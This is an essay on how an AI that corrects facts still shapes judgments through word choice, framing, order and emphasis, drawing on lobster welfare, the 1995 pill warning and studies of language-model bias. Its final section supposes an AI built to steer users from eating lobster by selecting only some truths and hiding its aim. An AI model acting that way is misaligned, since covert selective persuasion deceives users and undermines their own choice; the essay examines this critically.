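The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to separate the descriptive and evaluative functions of words like "rude". In his example, a boy spits in another boy's face and gets hit for it. The teacher tells the boy who hit back that it was rude, and he agrees with a grin. Hare concluded that people can accept that an act is rude without condemning it. Putnam answers that the boy may well think rudeness is bad but that this time the other boy deserved it. "It is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying because "rude" normally counts against an act, whereas there is no need to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

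Hare's other approach was to split a thick term into a description and an attitude, so that "cruel" would mean "causes deep suffering" plus disapproval. An AI could then keep the description and drop the disapproval. But the description doesn't pick out the right acts. Surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thinks nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using "cruel" or a synonym, because to apply the word well a person must be able to imagine the moral outlook behind it.

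The counterexamples seem to defeat that definition, though they can't show that every definition would fail. Other philosophers hold that speakers tend to convey the judgment when they use the word, but that it isn't part of the word's meaning. This dispute matters less for a fact-correcting AI than for philosophy of language, since the user will hear the judgment either way.

The AI can avoid "cruel" fairly easily by saying how long a lobster takes to die by each method and letting the user decide what to call it. But it couldn't automate this with a list of forbidden words, because a word like "ruthless" is an insult when applied to a landlord and often a compliment when applied to a chess player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that many writers think a thick concept can be negative in one context and positive in another.

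### Pain, nociception and distress

It is harder to avoid loaded words when the fact itself is about feeling. An AI that wants to tell a cook what happens to a lobster in boiling water could use any of three words:

- Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system. It requires no feeling, and a person under general anaesthetic can still have it.
- Pain is an unpleasant experience, usually one that goes with injury or the threat of it. An animal in pain feels something.
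- Distress is looser. Animal scientists often use it for stress that an animal can't cope with, and look for it in behaviour and body chemistry. In ordinary speech it means a felt state, much as "pain" does.

These words make different claims and don't just frame one fact in three ways. The LSE review gives good evidence that lobsters have nociceptors, the receptors that detect harmful stimuli. The claim that lobsters feel pain goes further, and could be false even if they have nociceptors.

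An AI that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to prefer "nociception". But if a cook has just said that lobsters feel no pain, and the AI replies that they "exhibit nociception", the cook may well take this as agreement. The word sounds technical, and people seldom use it about anyone they feel sorry for. "Distress" has the opposite problem. A biologist may use it to mean only that the animal's stress response is failing, while the cook may picture something like fear.

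The AI could explain the difference by saying, "Lobsters detect harmful heat. Whether they also feel pain is less certain, but there is substantial evidence that they do." This is probably the best short answer. The AI can give it without taking a moral view about lobsters, but it does have to judge what the cook wants to know. Someone who asks whether the animal minds being boiled is asking about experience, so an answer that only described receptors would be accurate but wouldn't address the question.

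"Pain" is also partly evaluative, since nearly everyone takes an animal's pain to be bad for the animal. An AI can't remove the evaluation in this case by choosing a more neutral word, because that word would refer to something else.

### Categories built on value judgments

A claim can also depend on a value judgment even when each word in it sounds neutral. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such claims "mixed". A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. (Prudential judgments are about what is good for a person.) One of her examples is that long commutes correlate with lower well-being.

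To test that claim, a psychologist has to define well-being. Some measure it as the balance of good feelings over bad ones, some as overall satisfaction with life, and some as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice can reverse a result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton whose title says that high income improves people's evaluation of life but not their emotional well-being. So whether economic growth makes people better off depends partly on which of these a researcher measures.

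Neither more evidence nor reporting a probability would remove this dependence. Alexandrova points out that mixed claims would still contain values even if scientists ignored all moral considerations when deciding how much evidence to demand.

The same is true of animal welfare. Fishers and shops put rubber bands on lobsters' claws, which stops the animals from injuring one another in a tank. Banding improves their welfare if welfare means freedom from injury, but not if it means being able to behave naturally. Counting injuries doesn't settle which of these to measure.

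The eugenicists' claim that "feeble-mindedness" runs in families was also mixed. If officials classed a woman as feeble-minded partly because they thought her a bad mother, then a study of whether feeble-mindedness was hereditary partly measured whom officials disapproved of. If an AI had corrected only the claim about heredity, a user could have gone on believing that the feeble-minded were a distinct class of people whose condition had another cause.

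### The pill warning of October 1995

On 19 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins that older pills did. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that about 1 in every 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in every 7,000 on the newer ones. The same data can be described as a relative increase of 100% or an absolute increase of 1 in 7,000. "Twice the risk" alarmed many women, and some stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy itself carries a higher risk of clots than either type.

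Abortions then rose. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, cites a report of 10,000 more abortions than expected and 30,000 extra conceptions. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year.

The evidence that the warning caused the rise is good. In *Health information and health outcomes*, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) compared the change from the months just before October 1995 to the months just after it with the change around the previous October. They estimate that the warning raised conceptions by 5.7 to 7.4% and abortions by 6.4 to 9.5%, depending on how many months they included. They found no such jump after October 1996 or October 1997, when there was no warning. The evidence available at the time was weaker. Ann Furedi, director of the Birth Control Trust, told The Independent then that nobody could "categorically prove" the connection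 but that no other explanation was convincing.

It is less clear how the warning led to more pregnancies. The usual account is that frightened women stopped taking the pill. But *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997), which used prescribing records, found that the number of women prescribed the pill hardly changed and that most changes were from newer to older types. The paper recommends that in any future scare, doctors should warn women that the pill can fail if they switch incorrectly. Some of the extra pregnancies may have come from incorrect switches. The records can't rule out the usual account, though, because a prescription doesn't show that a woman took the pills.

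There is even less evidence about the wording itself. Gigerenzer argues that women would not have panicked if the committee and the media had reported the absolute risk. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving only some women the figure of 1 in 7,000 and comparing the results. The committee also announced the risk at an emergency meeting with the media, which would have worried people however it expressed the number. Del Bono and colleagues measured the effect of the whole warning, without separating out the effect of the wording.

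The absolute figure also has weaknesses. Del Bono and colleagues write that later research disproved the doubled risk, but in a 2013 review the European Medicines Agency estimated the yearly risk at 9 to 12 clots per 10,000 women on these pills, compared with 5 to 7 on pills containing the older hormone levonorgestrel. That is a relative increase of about 70 to 80%, fairly close to the original warning of "twice the risk". The absolute increase, 4 or 5 in 10,000, is about three times the "1 in 7,000" that Gigerenzer reports, so in this case the relative figure was closer to the 2013 estimates than the absolute one.

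The more useful figure depends on who is deciding. A woman choosing a pill needs to know how likely a clot is, so the absolute figure suits her. A regulator responsible for 1.4 million women on the newer pills could multiply that number by 1 in 7,000 and expect 200 extra clots. That total sounds much worse than 1 in 7,000, though it describes the same risk.

Sometimes the category behind a number misleads more than its format. Gigerenzer discusses Rudy Giuliani's claim, in a 2007 campaign advertisement, that the chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and 44% in England. "Survival" here means being alive five years after diagnosis. If a group of men all die of prostate cancer at 70, and doctors diagnosed them at 67 because they had symptoms, their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening had found the cancer at 60, the rate would be 100%, even though they still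 died at 70. Americans had far more screening, and the two countries had about the same death rate from the disease. An AI that checked Giuliani's percentages against a table of survival rates could have passed them without noticing that the higher American figure didn't mean a lower death rate.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment on framing described the same outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose A. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme,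 while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording decided the answer for at least half of them (72 minus 22 is 50). Few framing effects are that large. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. ("Valence" means whether a description is positive or negative.) In experiments that gave each wording to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after the researchers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and omit null ones. If people were evenly split about an act under one wording, an effect of 0.22 would split them roughly 59% to 41% under the other.

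The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton had already argued that framing effects do less damage to moral judgment than people feared. Her paper *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?* (2016) replied to Sinnott-Armstrong, who later worked on the meta-analysis and had claimed that these effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. She argued that a statistically significant difference between two groups shows little about how many people's judgments the wording changed. From the experiments, she estimated that about 80% of the judgments would have been the same under either wording.

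That estimate is reassuring about people's moral judgment, but comparing groups measures only the net change, so the true number is higher if some people shift one way and some the other. The estimate is less reassuring for an AI with many millions of users. A person who favours the word "cruel" may sway a few friends, but a developer who builds the same habit into a model sways a small share of a very large audience, all in the same direction.

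### When it is rational to respond to a frame

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that responding to frames can be rational in cases more complicated than the disease problem. In that problem it looks like a simple mistake, because 200 survivors out of 600 and 400 deaths out of 600 are the same outcome. Bermúdez discusses Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon can see the sacrifice as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. He would rather obey Artemis than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his child. He knows throughout that obeying Artemis and murdering his child are the same act.

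On the standard theory of rational choice, this is incoherent, since nobody should rank one act both above and below another. Bermúdez thinks it can be a reasonable response to a real conflict. Each description draws attention to reasons the other leaves in the background, and someone who saw the sacrifice in only one way would understand it less well.

A cook may likewise see one act both as boiling an animal alive and as making a dish the way her grandmother did. Both descriptions are true, but they bring different reasons to mind. If Bermúdez is right, an AI that stripped out every frame would sometimes remove a consideration that the cook ought to weigh. That is a reason to offer more than one description, but it also complicates the aim of neutral wording, because the AI can't tell a frame that reveals a reason from one that only changes the reader's mood without some idea of what counts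 as a reason. "Two hundred will live" and "four hundred will die" plausibly differ only in the mood they create, but whether the grandmother's recipe is a reason to boil a lobster alive is a moral question.

### How language models settle contested words

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model can use one of a term's several legitimate meanings as if it were the only one. One example is a US insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a language model about the word's ordinary meaning, and it answered that the installation did count, with a tidy explanation. Models have given the opposite answer when prompted differently, so a judge who reads only one answer may mistake it for a fact about English.

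They call one resulting risk "normative smuggling", in which the model replaces the user's standards with its own and presents the result as neutral. If a hiring manager asks which applicant is most "qualified", the model may weigh productivity over teamwork without mentioning that it had to choose. It could do the same when a cook asks whether boiling is "humane". "Humane" might mean quick, painless, or no worse than the alternatives, and boiling could meet one of these standards and fail another.

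The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models do this. It also grants that a model must often pick one reading to be useful at all, but it cites a study to show that the readings vary. In that study, several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what served "humanity's benefit". Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that agreement might be worse, because it would hide that anyone had made a choice.

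Wording also affects how models judge what they read. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models judged who was at fault in each dispute, then judged rewritten versions meant to keep the moral conflict the same. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

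| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so the model answered freely | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the models' verdicts no more than their ordinary inconsistency did, but changing the point of view or the format of the question had a large effect. When the story's wording changed, the models changed about half of their verdicts that everyone was at fault and about 9% of their verdicts that only the other person was, so the instability was concentrated in the harder cases. Some attempts to sway the models backfired. For example, they were slightly more likely to blame a narrator who added a line such as "I don't think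 I did anything wrong here".

Two of these numbers probably overstate the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a story in the third person can change how intentional an act seems, which is morally relevant. The 55% figure relies on another model to sort free-form advice into five verdicts, and human checkers agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample. The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

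A fact-correcting AI would avoid the most direct form of this problem because it doesn't give verdicts, but it still has to read the user's account before correcting anything. "I cooked the lobsters" and "The man dropped live lobsters into boiling water" could describe the same event. If the point of view affects how a model assigns blame, it may also affect which facts the model includes in its correction.

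### Giving both wordings

One remedy is to give the user both versions, which works well for numbers. "The risk doubles, from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000" shows a woman the relative and absolute increases together. "Of 600 people, 200 will live and 400 will die" gives both outcomes in the disease problem. Anyone can calculate one version from the other, so the AI adds no view of its own by including both, though it still has to choose which to put first.

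Words are harder, because there is no fixed pair to give. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models show several readings of a contested term side by side and briefly explain where they differ. That would help with "humane", but someone has to decide which readings to include. Alexandrova raises this problem for scientists who hope to avoid choosing a definition of well-being by studying every definition. Those definitions could include knowledge of God or a meditative state, and since scientists can't use them all, they have to judge which are plausible.

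Some wordings also don't deserve equal space. A slaughterhouse may prefer "processing" to "killing", and an AI that always gave both terms would make the euphemism seem more respectable. In the 1927 debate over sterilization, an AI that looked for each side's vocabulary would have found supporters and many opponents using the term "feeble-minded". It could have given both sides' wording and still repeated the category without questioning it.

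### Letting the user define the term

The AI could instead ask the user what they mean. If a cook replies, "By pain I mean something like what I feel when I burn my hand," the AI can answer about experience and leave nociception aside. The philosopher Ernest Nagel recommended something similar for social science. In Alexandrova's version, the scientist replaces a mixed claim with a conditional one, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it." This reports what follows from a definition without endorsing that definition.

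Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgment to the choice of definition. Such choices recur throughout a study, she adds, so researchers can't leave them all to someone else at the start. Where the choice can't be avoided, she wants scientists to state their assumptions and check whether the result holds under rival definitions. If it doesn't, she wants them to consult the people affected. Her objection is strong against a government statistic, which imposes one definition on a whole country, but weaker against a conversation in which the user picks the definition, because the fact-correcting proposal is meant to leave value judgments with the user.

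A definition also leaves borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. The cook's definition settles which meaning of "pain" applies, but not how closely an experience must resemble the feeling of a burned hand to count. If a lobster has a brief, dim, unpleasant feeling, the AI must still decide whether to call it pain.

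Users can also choose definitions that protect what they already think. Suppose the cook defines pain as something only an animal with a cerebral cortex can have. Lobsters have no cortex, so "Lobsters feel no pain" is now true, and no experiment could show otherwise. An AI that accepted the definition would have nothing left to correct. It could instead point out that the definition also rules out pain in octopuses, whatever they do when injured, and ask whether the cook accepts that. If so, the AI can still report, without using the word "pain", that there is substantial evidence that lobsters have unpleasant experiences.

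## Emphasis and order: how true facts are given unequal weight

An AI that has chosen its facts about lobsters, checked them and worded each one plainly still has to decide what order to put them in and how much room to give each one. It could describe a lobster's death in boiling water at length and mention in the last line that killing it humanely costs more, or it could describe the costs at length and mention the death last. Both answers would be true, and both would cover suffering and cost. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes this kind of difference in "space, detail, and prominence" in its catalogue of political bias in chatbots.

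An AI that writes in sentences cannot avoid emphasis altogether, because it has to put one sentence before another. It might still try to base its emphasis only on the evidence.

### Evidential weight and moral weight

People who say that a fact deserves more weight may mean its evidential weight or its moral weight. Evidential weight is how strongly a fact supports or undermines a factual belief. Moral weight is how much it counts for or against a moral conclusion.

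A fact can have evidential weight without moral weight, or the reverse. The LSE team found that painkillers or similar substances change how lobsters react to harm. This makes it more likely that lobsters feel pain, but nobody thinks boiling an animal is wrong just because painkillers affect it. The fact that a lobster can take several minutes to die in boiling water is no evidence that lobsters feel pain, but it matters a great deal morally if they do.

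A fact-correcting AI can claim that it weighs facts only as evidence and leaves their moral weight to the user. But the facts in its answer appear in a single order, and a reader can't tell which kind of weight that order reflects. If the AI opens with a fact about suffering, the reader may well conclude that suffering matters most here, whatever the developers intended.

### Eight facts, six of them noticed

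An invented example shows how much uneven attention can matter. Suppose a cook thinks lobsters are as likely to feel pain as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. An AI gives the cook eight true facts, four on each side. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that lobsters feel pain, and each fact against halves them. If the cook takes in all eight, the odds end where they began:

(2 × 2 × 2 × 2) / (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 1, or 1 to 1

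Now suppose the four facts in favour come first, and the cook's attention drifts, so that only two of the four facts against sink in:

(2 × 2 × 2 × 2) / (2 × 2) = 4, or 4 to 1

The cook now thinks there is an 80% chance that lobsters feel pain. Everything the AI said was true and it showed all eight facts, but the effect on the cook was the same as if it had left two of them out.

This is only an illustration. Real facts differ in strength and can overlap (a second experiment on the same species usually adds less than the first), and few people revise their beliefs so neatly.

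The example also shows why evidential weight is easier to handle than moral weight. A cook who took in every fact would end at odds of 1 to 1, so developers have a target. They could test different layouts on readers and keep the one that leaves most of them near those odds. But suppose the user wants to know whether to ban live boiling, and four of the facts are about suffering and four are about the livelihoods of fishing families. A utilitarian and a defender of local traditions could take in all eight and reach different conclusions, each correct by their own principles. A developer who adjusted the layout until readers felt evenly torn would have decided that the suffering and the livelihoods have equal moral weight.

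### What readers do with order

Philosophers have recently started to study salience, meaning how prominent a fact is in a text or in someone's attention. Whiteley (2024), in *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language*, looks at cases where order seems not to matter, such as calling a scarf "orange and blue" rather than "blue and orange". Psychologists have found that whatever comes first is usually more salient to audiences. Readers and listeners rely more on what they process first, their attention fades, and they assume that speakers begin with what is important.

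This primacy effect is most reliable for topics that people find familiar, interesting or controversial. For unfamiliar or dull topics, such as Whiteley's example of a talk about the attributes of a species of snail, people may instead remember best what comes last. Lobsters could be either kind of topic, depending on the user. A campaigner might remember the AI's first fact best, while a bored cook might remember its last, so the AI can't be sure which position is more prominent.

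Whiteley describes an experiment in which participants read a young tennis player's remarks about "my mother and father" or "my father and mother" meeting the coach. When the father came first, 81.6% said he was the more relevant and involved parent, but only 53.5% said the same of the mother when she came first. Whiteley attributes the difference to people's existing association of fathers with sport, which the father-first order reinforced and the mother-first order worked against. Similarly, if most people think of lobsters as food, a fact about pain might need to come first just to be about as prominent as a fact about flavour.

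Order may also matter over a whole course of study. Jamieson and Radick redesigned a genetics course so that it began with how genes and environments interact, which standard textbooks leave until late. Afterwards, their students believed less strongly than students on the standard course that genes determine traits. But Jamieson and Radick had hoped to change only the order and had to change some of the content too, so the result doesn't show the effect of order alone.

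### Accurate information, distorted picture

*Harmful salience perspectives* (Whiteley 2022) describes a hypothetical journalist who must report one cost of Brexit, the rise in hate crime after the vote, and one benefit, the saving on EU membership fees. The journalist drafts two articles that differ only in which fact comes first. The costs will tend to stand out more to readers of the version that opens with hate crime, even if both facts get equal detail. These readers are unlikely to resist the emphasis, because the journalist never asks them to pay more attention to the costs.

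Whiteley thinks emphasis can do harm in two ways. It does instrumental harm when it leads people to false beliefs or bad behaviour. It does constitutive harm when it is bad in itself, as when someone keeps a private diary that always describes women's looks before their careers and men's careers before their looks. A critic could reply that the fault lies in the diarist's attitude, not the word order. Whiteley answers that expressing a bad attitude can be bad too. That answer is harder to apply to an AI, which may have no attitudes to express, but the instrumental criticism applies either way.

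Munton (2021), in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, argues that a person can be prejudiced against a group without disliking it or believing anything false about it. Some prejudice consists entirely in how readily certain information comes to mind, even if that information is accurate. Munton calls this pattern a salience structure. The podcast episode *Why Knowledge is Not Enough* compares it to a supermarket aisle, where what stands out depends on both the shop's arrangement of the products and the shopper's tastes. An AI controls only how the facts are arranged, but that can affect what the user does next. Munton's later book, *Priority and prejudice* (2025), is partly about how salience shapes the evidence people gather and the questions they pursue. For example, a cook who reads about pain first may go on to ask about stunning, while one who reads about cost first may ask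 about suppliers.

Gardiner argues in *Attunement* that disproportionate attention can mislead even when every claim is true and well supported. For example, people who often see news stories about violent crimes by immigrants will probably overestimate how common such crimes are, even if every story is true.

### Whether evidence can set the emphasis

Munton's account is somewhat encouraging for a fact-correcting AI, because it explains in epistemic terms what is wrong with a prejudiced salience structure. Whiteley takes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that shows how such a criticism can work. A 1991 book by Louis Farrakhan reported that a larger share of Jews than of white people as a whole in the US South owned slaves. Anderson explains that this was only because Southern Jews were concentrated in urban areas, where rates of slave ownership were higher. Readers who don't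 know that may draw a false conclusion from a true figure. Whiteley adds that a version with all the context could still be biased if it put every damaging fact first. An AI could avoid the false conclusion by giving the explanation right next to the figure, and would need only epistemic values to see why it should.

This works because the readers' mistake would be a factual one. An epistemic rule for how much space to give different harms is harder to find. One candidate is to give each harm space in proportion to how often it happens. Suppose a medicine gives 1 in 10 patients a mild headache and causes fatal liver failure in 1 in 10,000. Under this rule, its leaflet would have 1,000 times as many words about headaches as about liver failure. If the writer instead gives each harm space in proportion to its frequency times its severity, the two get equal space only if fatal liver failure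 is exactly 1,000 times as bad as a mild headache. Most people would think it is far worse than that, but they couldn't establish this by counting patients.

Emphasising grave harms causes trouble too, as the crime stories show. Readers take the amount of space something gets as a sign of both how common it is and how much it matters, so no amount of space gives the right impression of both when a harm is rare but grave. Adding a number to the warning, as in "This medicine can cause fatal liver failure, in about 1 in 10,000 patients," keeps readers from thinking the harm is common. But the warning still comes before the headaches because death is so bad.

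Gardiner's guidelines mix the two kinds of value. People may dwell on a risk to the extent that it is probable, but also if it is severe or if they can do something about it, and their attention should "reflect moral considerations". Yet Gardiner defends purism, the view that only truth-relevant factors such as evidence can justify a belief. Gardiner suggests that when a belief about someone seems to wrong them, the fault may lie in how much attention the believer pays to it. Purism therefore supports only part of the fact-correcting proposal, because an AI could form all its beliefs about lobsters from evidence alone and still need moral values to decide which of them to dwell on.

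Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, go further and deny that anything is salient in itself. Most people shown a black-and-white picture of a fruit bowl with one yellow banana will notice the banana, but someone who attends to round things would notice the oranges. What people find salient reveals what they care about. If they are right, no study of lobsters could show which facts about them ought to stand out. The AI could still base its emphasis, like its choice of facts, on any values the user has stated.

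### False balance

Journalists can make the opposite mistake, called false balance, by giving two sides equal space when the evidence strongly favours one. Many news outlets did this with climate change, pairing a climate scientist with someone who denied that humans were warming the planet, as if researchers were evenly divided.

The odds model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose seven facts each double the odds of a claim and one halves them, as before. A reader who starts at 1 to 1 reaches 64 to 1 after taking in all eight facts, but stays at 1 to 1 after getting only one from each side.

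On a factual question like this one, an AI should give each side space in proportion to the evidence, which it can do without any moral view about the climate. But it should not measure the evidence by the number of experts on each side, since many experts in 1927 were wrong about heredity.

But many questions are partly moral. Suppose a user asks whether restaurants should stop boiling lobsters alive. Under the rule for climate science, the AI would emphasise whatever researchers had documented best, which is no better a guide here than it was to choosing facts. If the AI gave every consideration equal room, it would risk false balance about whether lobsters feel pain. It has to separate the factual and moral parts of the question and use a different rule for each, but it can get a rule from the evidence only for the factual part.

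### How language models shift emphasis

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models change emphasis when they summarise text. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

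To test whether the summaries favoured early material, the researchers split each source into thirds and measured how similar in meaning the summary was to each. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than a set margin. All six models are old or small by current standards, but the newer ones were not better. Gemma 3's review summaries favoured early material in 23.7% of cases, while none of the four oldest models exceeded 7.6%.

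The researchers also tested whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people and picked examples in which the framing had changed drastically. Some participants read neutral or negative reviews, and others read summaries that had made those reviews positive. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original. That gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though the abstract describes the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

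That is a large effect, but the kind of change that produced it was rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the results for four of the models. Only about 4% of their review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. More often, the summaries toned praise down to neutral. The experiment therefore shows that a drastic change of emphasis can sway readers, but it doesn't show how much a typical summary sways them.

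A change in sentiment label between a review and its summary isn't always a distortion either. In one example, a reviewer first calls a tablet fun and useful, then complains about its storage and battery, and finally returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but GPT-3.5's summary of it negative, so the summary counted as biased. But someone deciding whether to buy the tablet would probably most want to know that the reviewer returned it.

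A peer reviewer similarly objected that summarising means choosing what to emphasise. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should keep the judgment of the person who wrote it, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer who weighed up the reports accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, reasoning that there would be no point in summarising an interview if every part mattered equally.

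Alessa and colleagues also had no human summaries for comparison. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) makes that comparison for news and reports that several large models put an evaluative slant on events more often than human writers did. The rate varied with the model's size, its training and the topic.

*Soft Deception by Design* reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for low-rated hotels. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) describes a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, which found that AI summaries raised purchase rates and led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. This doesn't show that the summaries misled anyone, since a good summary also saves time. But users who stop reading the original reviews can't notice when a summary has changed the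 emphasis.

### Random order and equal space

If an AI shuffled its facts for each user, each side would come first equally often, but each user would still read the facts in one order. In the odds model, half the cooks would end up at 4 to 1 that lobsters feel pain and half at 4 to 1 that they don't. Their average estimate would be 50%, which is what the evidence supports, but no individual cook would hold that estimate.

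Shuffling doesn't cancel the associations readers bring either. If everyone in the tennis experiment picked one parent or the other, a random order would have led about 64% to pick the father and 36% the mother. Always putting the mother first came much closer to an even split. Whiteley suggests that speakers may sometimes have a duty to reverse a conventional order that encourages false or harmful beliefs. An AI that did this for lobsters would put pain first because most people overlook it. Its developers would have to decide that people ought to think about lobsters' pain more than they do, which goes beyond correcting a factual mistake.

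Giving each fact equal space risks false balance on factual questions, and the result depends on how the AI counts the facts. It could treat "lobsters are probably sentient" as one fact or split it into three findings about receptors, brain regions and painkillers. If each finding got as much space as the cost of stunning, the case for pain would get three times as much space as the cost.

Remedies of both kinds have had disappointing results in language models. In an earlier version of their paper, Alessa and colleagues tried them on Llama 3 8B with the Amazon reviews. When the model summarised each third of a review separately and at equal length, the summaries covered the whole review better, but the share that favoured early material rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Shuffling a review's sentences before the model read them raised that share to 11.5%, and changes of sentiment rose from 14.5% to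 21.2%. Telling the model to be an unbiased summariser raised the share that favoured early material to 22.9%. None of the 18 remedies they tested worked in every case. But these remedies were meant to change how a model summarises, so the results don't show that shuffling the facts in a finished answer would fail.

Order affects a model's conclusions as well as its writing. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on conflicting documents and found that changing their order shifted its answer, but changing how the prompt presented the sources shifted it about four times as much. The effect of order also varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and how closely the documents repeated each other, so developers can't correct for it everywhere using a single measurement.

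A more modest remedy is for the AI to explain its order, for example by saying, "These findings are ordered by how strongly they bear on whether lobsters feel pain." The reader then knows that the order reflects the strength of the evidence and needn't take it as a view about what matters. This is probably the best policy for factual questions. For moral ones, the AI could ask the user what to put first.

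A model may not be able to explain accurately what guides its emphasis. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 13 models by having them write summaries of different lengths and checking which questions each summary still answered. The models mostly prioritized the same information, but their priorities matched people's only weakly, and asking the models about those priorities didn't reveal them. A user who asks a second model may therefore get much the same emphasis and mistake it for independent confirmation.

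Developers would therefore have to study what a model writes rather than rely on its explanations, and they would learn little from a single answer. Gardiner describes Ariana, who wonders whether her vegan daughter gets enough iron. This is harmless once but may be too much if she does it every day, so the fault usually lies in the habit. Similarly, an AI may have a good reason to open one answer with the lobster's pain. Its developers could count how often it opens with pain, price or tradition over thousands of conversations about seafood. That would reveal the habit, but they would need a view of how often each ought to come first before they could call it lopsided.

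## When selective truth becomes manipulation

An accident of training might lead an AI to open most of its answers about seafood with the lobster's pain. But developers could also deliberately build an AI to get people to stop eating lobster, while allowing it to state only truths. Suppose someone planning a dinner asks this AI about cooking lobster. It replies that there is substantial evidence that lobsters are sentient, that they can take several minutes to die in boiling water, that they can live for decades in the sea, and that most people could stay healthy without eating any. It never mentions that a competent cook can kill a lobster with a knife in about ten seconds.

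Many people would call this manipulative, but a well-meaning adviser with room for four facts might have picked the same four. Any answer leaves out nearly everything, so something other than omission must distinguish manipulation from ordinary selection.

### Accounts of manipulation

Deliberately choosing how to present a choice can be manipulative even if every presentation pushes people in some direction. Some people deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers them with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He sees a rival for the job standing near the door and bumps him out just as it closes. Jones had to bump into somebody, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, an AI has to put some fact first, but developers who choose the order because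 it will change what people eat can't excuse their choice by saying that some order was unavoidable.

The purpose of a selection seems to matter, but philosophers disagree about what makes a purposeful influence manipulative. On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink. On a strict version of this account, the campaigning AI isn't manipulative, because it gives the user four facts to think about. On a looser version, any influence that isn't rational is manipulative. That includes the order of the facts to some extent, since whatever comes first tends to stand out whether or not it matters most. But the looser version would also make every AI answer manipulative, as well as dressing up for a job interview.

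Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. The campaigning AI fits this definition as long as users think it is simply answering their questions. The definition also suggests that the AI could remedy this by first saying, "My developers want people to stop eating lobster." That would be a real improvement, but the AI would still be leaving out the fact about the knife.

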